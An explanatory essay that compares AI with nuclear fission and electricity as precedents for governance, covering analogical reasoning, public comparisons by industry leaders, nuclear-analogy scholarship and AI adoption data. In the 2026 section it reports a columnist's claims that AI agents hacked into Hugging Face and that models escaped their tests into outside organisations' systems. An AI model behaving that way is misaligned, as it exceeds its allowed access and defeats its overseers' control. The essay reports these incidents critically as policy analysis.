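# AI compared with nuclear and electrical technology, and whether self-improvement sets it apart

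## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that used to require human thought, such as translating, writing software or proving theorems. Governments, companies and researchers are working out which laws, treaties, standards and inspections should bind the people who build and use AI. Many of them look to earlier technologies for guidance, often electricity and nuclear fission. Electricity spread through the whole economy over several decades and came under ordinary rules for safety and supply. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and it led to a bomb by 1945, after which states tried to contain the technology through treaties and inspections.

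Which of these earlier technologies, if either, should guide the governance of AI? Neither could improve itself, but AI might, because AI systems write software and are themselves largely software. If that happens, perhaps no precedent from a technology that could not improve itself is worth much.

### Fission, reactors and bombs

Nuclear energy comes from the nucleus, the dense core of an atom. When a neutron, one of the particles found in nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, that nucleus can split into two smaller ones and release two or three more neutrons, a process called fission. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *What is Nuclear Energy?* gives barium and krypton as a typical pair of fragments. The new neutrons can split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, the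 fragments fly apart at high speed and make the surrounding atoms vibrate, and this vibration is the heat that a power station uses.

Whether the reaction lasts depends on how many of the new neutrons split another nucleus. *What Is Nuclear Energy?*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains that if each fission leads to exactly one more, the reaction runs at a steady rate, and otherwise it grows or shrinks exponentially. The average number of new fissions per fission is the multiplication factor, k.

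Few materials can keep such a reaction going. Fissile materials have nuclei that split when they capture slow neutrons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fissile material* names uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the three main kinds. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction by itself. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is hard and expensive because the two forms are almost identical chemically. Reactors make plutonium by irradiating uranium, and a chemical plant then separates it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls the lack of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. This scarcity has shaped much of what states have done about nuclear weapons.

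A nuclear reactor controls the same reaction that a bomb uses to release as much energy as possible in an instant. In a reactor, control rods and the arrangement of the fuel limit how many neutrons reach fresh uranium-235. A coolant carries off the heat, which makes steam that turns a generator. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a typical reactor contains about 60 tons of uranium, of which only about three are uranium-235. Bombs use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 per cent or more, but the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that any highly enriched uranium could be used in a bomb, given enough material and expertise. The Hiroshima bomb drove two pieces of highly enriched uranium together, and the Nagasaki bomb crushed a sphere of plutonium.

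*Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023), a public explainer from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, concludes that nuclear weapons and commercial reactors are "completely different". That is a fair description of the machines but less true of the industry behind them. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to produce weapons-grade uranium, and that even the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel is usable in a weapon. A country with a civilian nuclear programme therefore has much of what it would need for a military one.

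### Electricity as a service and as a general-purpose technology

A dynamo converts motion, such as that of a steam engine, into electric current. Wires carry the current to a motor elsewhere, which converts it back into motion. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this arrangement replaced the belts that had carried power through factories, and how demand for electric light led to central power stations. Central stations made electricity a network service. Customers draw current from a shared supply and need not own or understand a dynamo. Such a network also makes regulation easier, because the wires lead back to a known supplier.

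Economists class electricity as a general-purpose technology. The term goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), who defined it in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* by three features: many sectors use the technology, it has inherent room for technical improvement, and its improvement makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Wide use alone does not qualify a technology. Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power* that the screw is used in almost every industry but lacks the required variety of uses, because it only fastens things. In the account of Baily and colleagues, the light bulb made workplaces safer and more productive, but its direct effect on growth ended once everyone had it, whereas the dynamo continued to prompt other inventions.

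Factory electrification illustrates the third mark. Ding and Dafoe say that an owner who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved very little energy, while Baily and colleagues count that swap as a real gain in most factories. Both agree that electric power also made a different kind of factory possible. Once each machine had its own motor, the layout no longer had to follow a central shaft.

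The second defining feature of a general-purpose technology, that it keeps getting better, matters most for the doubt about self-improvement. The definition doesn't specify who makes the improvements, though with dynamos and motors it was always engineers.

### How an AI model is made

The most capable systems today are general-purpose AI, which means one system can summarise a report, write a program and describe a photograph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them. Each system's core is a neural network, a mathematical structure of many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The developer shows the network an enormous collection of examples, and whenever the network's output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce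 the error, so nobody sets them by hand.

In pre-training, the first long stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The money goes on chips, data and skilled people, and better algorithms reduce how much of these a developer needs.

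Training produces a set of weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A company that keeps them on its own computers and sells access over the internet is somewhat like a power company, because it can monitor or cut off the service its customers receive. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control and cannot recall them. Capabilities can also spread without the weights, in a way that plutonium cannot. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples.

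A model by itself turns inputs into outputs. Developers make it into an agent by adding software that gives it a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a computer to operate. The agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and plans again, with much less human supervision than a chatbot needs. Such agents already do software engineering and research tasks, which matters for self-improvement because developing better training algorithms involves both.

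Older inventions have sped up research too. Baily and colleagues call them "inventions of methods of invention" and give the compound microscope as an example. They argue that generative AI, which produces text, code or images, has features of both these inventions and general-purpose technologies. The microscope helped biologists study cells but did little to improve the design of microscopes. Self-improvement would require AI to repeatedly speed up research on AI itself. People who speak of AI evolving without human intervention may mean this or one of several other things.

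### Dual-use and general-purpose

A technology is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Ding and Dafoe define the term more narrowly, as having both commercial and military uses, which leaves out crime. Under either definition, "dual-use" describes what people can do with a technology, while "general-purpose" describes how widely it spreads and what further changes it leads to. Ding and Dafoe argue that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but not every dual-use technology is general-purpose.

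Electricity is both general-purpose and dual-use. It lit homes and drove lathes, but armies also used it for searchlights against night attacks, and navies used it for wireless telegraphy and to control their guns. AI is another example, if it is a general-purpose technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that systems that write working code also help people create malware. Aircraft are dual-use because they carry both passengers and bombs, but Ding and Dafoe argue that they are not general-purpose, because an aircraft engine has few other applications. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars classify aircraft differently.

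The familiar argument that AI is general-purpose, like electricity, therefore does not settle which precedent fits, because a general-purpose technology can also have the dangers of a dual-use technology like fission. Calling AI "dual-use" does not establish how dangerous it is either, since the term covers searchlights as well as hydrogen bombs. Judging how much harm AI could do requires separate evidence.

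### How an argument from analogy works

In its barest form, an argument from analogy runs as follows. Two things are alike in some known respects; the first has a further feature; so the second probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that nobody has ever found an acceptable general rule for telling the good arguments of this form from the bad. A condition on the causes does much of the work, however. With the condition added, the argument reads:

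1. Both things have property P.
2. In the first thing, P explains outcome Q.
3. So we should expect Q in the second thing.

The argument depends on the second line. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* lists whales among the classic cases where analogy misleads. Like fish, whales have fins and smooth, tapering bodies and live in the sea. Most fish lay eggs, but whales do not. None of the shared properties is the reason fish lay eggs, so finding more likenesses of the same sort would not have made the analogy more reliable.

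Norton himself thinks that even a causal link is not enough. Living under water helps explain why fish have gills, but whales also live under water and have lungs. Whales differ from fish in the respect that matters, since they come up for air. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, added a condition to cover such cases: the essential properties and causes in the first thing must not be among the known differences between the two.

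Some philosophers find the demand for a known cause too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" studied in laboratories, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he conjectured, correctly, that it would also attract lightning, though he had no theory of why. But Franklin concluded only that the idea deserved an experiment, and one was available. Someone who proposes to copy a treaty or a regulator usually has no easy way to test the idea first, and so has more need to know why the original worked.

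The doubt about self-improvement points to a difference between AI and the older technologies, but a difference weakens an argument only if it affects the link between P and Q. Suppose that nuclear inspection worked because bomb-makers need a scarce physical material, and that AI developers likewise need scarce chips. Self-improvement would weaken the argument that inspection would also work for AI if it led to algorithms that need far fewer chips. It might not affect an argument about some other rule at all, so the objection has to be tested against each lesson separately.

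### Technology, risks and institutions

People who compare AI with "nuclear" may mean different things. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found that the analogy is "not monolithic". Some comparisons concern the technology itself, such as whether chips are like uranium or whether software is too easy to copy for the analogy to hold. Others concern the risks, such as the scale of a possible catastrophe or the pressure from rivals to be less cautious. A third group concerns the institutions that states built in response, including treaties, international inspectors and the domestic agencies that license power stations. Comparisons with electricity can likewise concern the technology (generators), its risks (electrocution) or its institutions (utility regulators).

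Technologies can be alike at one of these levels without being alike at the others. Someone may think that software is nothing like uranium and still want AI companies to report accidents as reactor operators do. Two technologies could also threaten harm on the same scale while only one of them involves anything an inspector can count.

Hatz goes further and argues that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, makes bold proposals respectable, and provides warnings about what may fail. The first two uses require little similarity because neither involves a prediction. A warning does involve one, so it has to meet the same test as any other argument from analogy. Hatz reports one such warning from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control. On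 one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and a rival would likewise reject an AI plan that locked in one country's lead. Here P is the locked-in lead and Q is the rival's refusal. The argument depends on a similarity between governments, and would be just as strong or weak if chips had nothing in common with uranium.

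## Who has compared AI with electricity and the atom, and why

By 2014, people were publicly comparing AI with both electricity and nuclear technology. They were trying to convey how much AI would matter, not proposing treaties or regulators. Proposals to copy particular institutions came later, mostly from 2023 onwards, and most drew on the nuclear comparison.

### Electricity

Wladawsky-Berger (2014) asked whether AI was the next in a line of tools that included electricity, cars and the internet, or something different because it embodies intelligence. He placed himself and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, in the "AI-as-a-tool camp". Kelly later explained his view in a TED talk quoted in insideHPC's *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution* (2017). He described a farmer who makes an electric pump by adding electricity to a hand pump, and said that thousands of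 such steps made the Industrial Revolution. Suppliers would now distribute AI over a grid, he said, and the electric pump would become a "smart pump". An entrepreneur can use this as a recipe by taking something that exists and adding AI.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, turned the comparison into a slogan. His Stanford talk was titled "Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity", and *Video of the Week* (Cummings, 2017) dates it to 25 January 2017. Lynch (2017) reported for Stanford's business school that Ng could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years". Ng expected quick results, whereas people often cite electricity as a reason for patience because it took decades to spread. He thought a shortage of data and skilled people was holding companies back.

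Ng also dismissed the fear of killer robots, which he likened to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He based this on his belief that AI had no clear path to sentience, not on the comparison with electricity. He did worry about jobs, and he wanted governments to pay unemployed people to study. He often spoke to business audiences. According to its abstract, a later version of the talk, *AI is the New Electricity*, would discuss "how AI can transform your business".

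Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, ranked AI above electricity. Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* reported on 20 January 2018 that he had made the comparison in an interview with Recode and MSNBC. He pointed out that people had learned to harness fire and overcome its dangers (Computing, *Google boss Sundar Pichai claims that AI will be "more profound"*). Four days later, at Davos, he called AI "more profound than electricity or fire" and asked for international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement. World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) also quotes him as saying that countries needed to "demilitarize AI". Fortune (2023) reported that he made the comparison again in April 2023 on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where he said the technology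 would one day be far more capable than anything seen before.

Electricity is a helpful comparison for people who sell AI or invest in it, because almost everyone agrees that electrification was worth the trouble, and a customer who missed it would have fallen behind. But Pichai's remarks at Davos show that someone can use the comparison and still want countries to negotiate about military AI.

### The atom

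On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced the post and explained the theory behind it, that an AI able to make itself smarter would quickly surpass human intelligence. The possibility of self-improvement was thus part of the case for calling AI worse than nuclear weapons, though others now raise it as an objection to using nuclear precedents. Musk was comparing only how dangerous the two technologies are, which requires much less similarity between them than a proposal to copy a treaty.

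Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, used nuclear history to reassure people about AI. In March 2019, at the launch of a Stanford institute for AI, he said that few technologies had been "both promising and dangerous". *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (The Stanford Daily, 2019) reports that he then mentioned nuclear weapons and nuclear energy and added "so far so good". The institute's own account, *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (Stanford HAI, 2019), leaves out those last four words, which makes the remark read more like a warning. In July 2023, Gates compared AI with cars and nuclear weapons, which had also frightened the public, and argued, according to Fortune (2023), that people were overdramatising both the good and the bad that AI would do.

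In May 2023 the nuclear comparison became tied to specific policies. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) recounts a US Senate hearing at which Senator Peter Welch said that nobody may build a nuclear reactor without a licence and that the same should hold for AI systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this "a great analogy". On 22 May Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023), about future AI systems far more capable than people in most fields. They argued that governments could not wait for a disaster before acting on a risk to human existence, and gave nuclear energy as a familiar example of such a risk. They said that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would eventually need "something like an IAEA", with authority to inspect systems and restrict their use.

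In the same post, OpenAI said the risks of existing AI were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and asked governments not to impose licences or audits on less capable models. It was therefore proposing nuclear-style control for systems that nobody had yet built, while exempting its current products. This suited the company, but it could also be right if the danger begins only above a certain level of capability.

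Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since many signatories were selling the technology. Marketing is a poor explanation of the whole list, because university scientists signed too.

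The statement was about priorities. It gave no probability of extinction and did not claim that AI resembles a bomb. The press release's headline was less precise and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". On 12 June, within a fortnight of the statement, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and told reporters that experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (Guterres (2023), *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). If he had the May statement in mind, he had turned a sentence about what governments should attend to into an estimate of how great the danger was.

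Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported that, at the same briefing, Guterres favoured an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. He favoured this model because the IAEA is based on knowledge and has some regulatory powers, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (2023). Addressing the Security Council in July, he also named the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. The climate panel assesses research but does not carry out inspections. According to the United Nations account of his speech, he wanted a body that would gather expertise and make it available to governments, a much narrower role than that of the inspectorate OpenAI had described.

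### One history, several policies

People who compare AI with the atom can want opposite things. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a precedent for a government that wants to be first. Hatz notes that a US government commission proposed an AI initiative on that model in 2024. The Center for AI Safety instead recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bombs, later called for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. These aims conflict because a state can hardly keep a programme secret while inviting its rivals to inspect it.

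Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a bargain that Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict essential supplies to states that stayed out. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Some people also want an AI equivalent of the IAEA, which states created in 1957, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023). That was twelve years after Hiroshima, and several states already had the bomb.

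Kamel also worries that the military associations of the nuclear comparison will cause harm. Fission became a weapon during a world war, whereas private laboratories developed modern AI in a time of relative peace. He fears that governments that see AI as a new arms race will restrict trade and research in ways that make an arms race more likely.

Analogies help people picture a new technology, anticipate its effects and design institutions for it, according to work by Schwarz-Plaschg (2018) that Hatz cites. But people can also choose a comparison because it suits a policy they already want, so the comparison may not have shaped the policy. They have many to choose from. A review by Matthijs Maas (2023), which Hatz also cites, includes fire, the human brain and first contact with aliens. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mention a list of 55 analogies from researchers at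 Cambridge.

Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security, while two texts that have already been adopted, the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, draw on other sources, such as product-safety law.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works to find out what scholars had learned from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". She also checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She excluded any that discussed the analogy without engaging with nuclear history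 or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI.

These rules suit a review meant to collect lessons, but they also limit what it can show. Authors who look for lessons in nuclear history will usually find some, and we cannot learn from the 43 works how often someone looked, found nothing useful and wrote about something else. Hatz also counts Cold War rivalry in general as part of the nuclear domain, so some of the lessons have little to do with nuclear technology.

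She sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **Early development.** These works study the years when scientists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one, and the first attempts at control afterwards. Toby Ord (2022) argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build powerful systems. Even with wartime security the main ideas would leak, and rivals would be close behind.
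- **International security.** Here scholars borrow from theories of deterrence and competition. One model, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), has the awkward result that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions.** The IAEA is a frequent model, though most works that discuss it also stress its limits, and many authors would rather combine parts of several institutions.
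- **Domestic safety.** This is a fairly new group and the most optimistic. Its authors look at how regulators license reactors, assign liability and learn from accidents.

The emphasis in comparisons between AI and nuclear technology has shifted from the uncertainty of the 1940s towards the treaties and regulators of later decades. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history will become the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one.

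### Can a difference count against the comparison?

Hatz values nuclear history for its concepts, warnings and bold ideas, and also for its differences from AI, since it is useful to know if a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This makes the comparison hard to fault, because we can learn what to copy from the similarities and what to avoid from the differences.

Her own material shows that differences between the technologies do matter. She reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Ord's argument for starting safety research early would also be much weaker if AI companies could guard their ideas much better than Los Alamos did.

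Hatz recalls that the physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt. Bohr's example shows that a serious person can propose something this bold, whether or not AI resembles nuclear technology, but it does not show that the proposal would work.

Hatz is right that a list of differences between AI and nuclear technology is no reason to stop studying nuclear history. Critics, however, are often objecting to a specific proposal, such as an IAEA for AI, and Hatz agrees with many of them that directly copying the agency would be inappropriate. The differences would still count against studying nuclear history for a particular problem in AI if aviation or medicine turned out to teach more about it.

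### The comparisons in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI based its nuclear comparison on systems that did not yet exist, but by September 2026 a columnist could point to incidents. In *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, Jagannathan (2026) cites OpenAI's agents hacking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models getting out of their tests and into the systems of three outside organisations. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Jagannathan wants global rules stronger than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though he thinks the chances of getting them are bleak.

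His argument that AI is the greater threat also relies on the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak support because deterrence, treaties or luck may explain that record, and it isn't evidence about AI. The incidents are better evidence, but they show only that companies lost control of some agents, not that AI poses a danger on the scale of nuclear war.

A 2026 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, defends the nuclear comparison because AI could also do great harm, and calls for a disarmament treaty between the United States and China. The columnist expects that attempts at regulation will probably fail. The column also calls AI the most general of general-purpose technologies, a term economists use for electricity.

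An opinion article in Mint objects that the Manhattan Project and AI are "polar opposites". The US government started the bomb project, oversaw it, understood the science and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas companies run AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, which supports the contrast. Because the government owned the bomb laboratories, it could decide what to keep secret and whom to supply. Lessons that depend on such ownership apply poorly to AI. Lessons from reactor licensing are less affected, because a licence lets the state control what others build.

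In 2019 Gates said that because the research was in companies and universities, the government "just doesn't see it in the same way" as it saw earlier technologies. A government could remedy that by requiring companies to report what they are building, without taking them over.

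## The electricity comparison

American factories took more than forty years to get most of the benefit of electric power. During the same decades, Americans learned to prevent electrical fires and brought electric companies under public control. People who liken AI to electricity draw on both parts of this history. If AI also spreads slowly, workers and governments will have time to adjust. And if insurers, engineers and state commissions could make electricity safe, perhaps similar bodies can do the same for AI.

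### The dynamo in the factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why productivity had grown disappointingly slowly while microelectronics spread through the economy. He thought electricity would have puzzled an observer in 1900 in much the same way. Thomas Edison had demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in New York in 1882. Yet by the turn of the century, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures that Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes from David. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) found that electric motors made up about 78 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

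The delay had a lot to do with the layout of steam-powered factories, where one engine drove every machine through a central shaft and belts. History News Network describes how owners stacked workshops on several floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, even if that made no sense for the work.

Owners electrified these buildings in three stages, according to *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*. First they used a big electric motor to turn the old shaft. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor. Most of the gain came from reorganising the factory. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that without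 heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Owners had good reason to keep steam-driven mills that still worked, and David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to this. Power also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large central stations took over from generators in individual plants. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built new factories around separate motors. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after some three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which is hard to explain by separate inventions in each.

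David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories because a careless worker could disrupt the whole flow of production. So the forty-year lag was partly an accident of American history, and other general-purpose technologies need not follow it. According to IMF (2025), information technology brought faster and larger productivity gains than steam did in its early years. Slow change can also be hard on workers. In the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, according to the same article, real wages stagnated even as output per worker rose.

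### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, bases a general view of AI on histories like this one. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while remaining a tool that people control, and they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that could soon become superintelligent.

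Their argument depends on separating several steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People begin to use the products, and eventually organisations change their procedures and legislators change laws to make better use of them. In the factory example, inventors had the dynamo and the motor by the 1880s, and early adopters attached motors to old shafts, but most of the gain came only with the new layout.

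A different obstacle slows each step. People expect software to behave consistently, and Narayanan told O'Reilly that developers were still working out how to build such products from unreliable language models. He and Kapoor had earlier given the example of an AI travel agent that books the right destination nine times out of ten. It can do the task, but nobody would want to rely on it. Even when a product works, users need time to learn what it is good for. Organisations can take far longer to adapt. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

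In September 2025 they restated the thesis in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI progress stalling. They told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that their disappointment was no reason to agree with the thesis.

The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose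 only slightly, from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

The thesis is hard to refute. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that many readers find it almost tautological. They decline to say what the world will look like in 2035, but they expect 2027 to look much like 2025.

### Use and effects in 2026

ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. In the 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan played down a popular chart that showed it reaching 100 million users in two months. They said that growth slowed once curious people had tried it, and that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. The number of users has grown sixfold since then, so they were wrong to give that slowdown much weight.

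Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. When the US Census Bureau asked American firms whether they had recently used AI, about 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half would be using it by early 2031, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. An older version of the question asked only about AI used in producing goods and services, and gave lower figures. Using that version, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in late 2025 that use had slipped by a percentage point to 11 per cent, weighted by employment. It also cited work by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues, who found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 to 37 per cent between June and September 2025. The Census figures have risen since then, which suggests that adoption had not peaked.

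The effects on business are much harder to find. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat at 37 per cent. The US National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 (reported by the Japanese news site @IT in *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026). On average, 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years.

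A Goldman Sachs survey of small American businesses, described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), shows the same gap. Of the owners surveyed, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the respondents had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

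David measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors, whereas these surveys may count a firm as an AI user because one employee consulted a chatbot. The share of working hours spent using AI is a closer match. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. By that measure, AI had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories by 1899. The estimate predates the agents of 2026, which can work for hours unattended.

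The use of AI can spread much faster than its effects. Trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, while trying a motor meant buying one, but AI often speeds up only a small part of a job. If a task takes up a share *s* of a team's time and AI does it *a* times faster, the team needs (1 − *s*) + *s*/*a* of the time it needed before. For example, if drafting documents takes a tenth of the week and AI makes it instantaneous, the team still needs nine-tenths of the week for its other work. To save more, the team has to change how it does that work, as factory owners did when they moved their machines.

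Some gains also never appear in a company's earnings. If all firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Kapoor and Narayanan think that in fields such as law the gains may disappear, because each side uses AI to produce more work for the other. McKinsey's 37 per cent could therefore understate how much AI has changed firms, though the executives' answers about productivity suggest that it has not changed most of them much.

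These figures fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account, but they also fit a simpler one, that the AI of 2023 to 2025 was not good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the effects to lag even when models improve, while under the simpler account they should jump. Models improved a great deal in the year when McKinsey's figure stayed flat, which somewhat supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but a year is short compared with the time the dynamo took to have its effects.

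There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag than electricity's. Much of electricity's delay came from old mills that were too good to knock down, and a company can adopt new software without demolishing anything. AI has also become cheaper far more quickly than electric power did. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in August 2024 that the cost of a given level of capability had fallen more than a hundredfold in 18 months. The part of David's explanation that best applies to AI is the need to reorganise work, which is a reason to expect a lag, but not one of forty years.

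### What slow adoption leaves out

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. She is right, because a new kind of technology can spread slowly, as the early electrical industry did. But using electricity to forecast how fast AI will affect the economy requires only that the causes of delay be similar.

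Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a more important assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, that researchers make progress partly by learning from what happens when people use their products. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that another group of forecasters published the same month, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its laboratory. That company would invent, supply and use the AI itself, so if AI sped up its research, the company could skip most of the steps that delayed the dynamo. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the company would still face limits outside the laboratory, which no improvement in the AI's design could remove.

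Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted that AI's effects on employment looked normal so far, but thought that its risks did not and that they justified stopping companies from selling some products. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for ordinary policy on misuse depends instead on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

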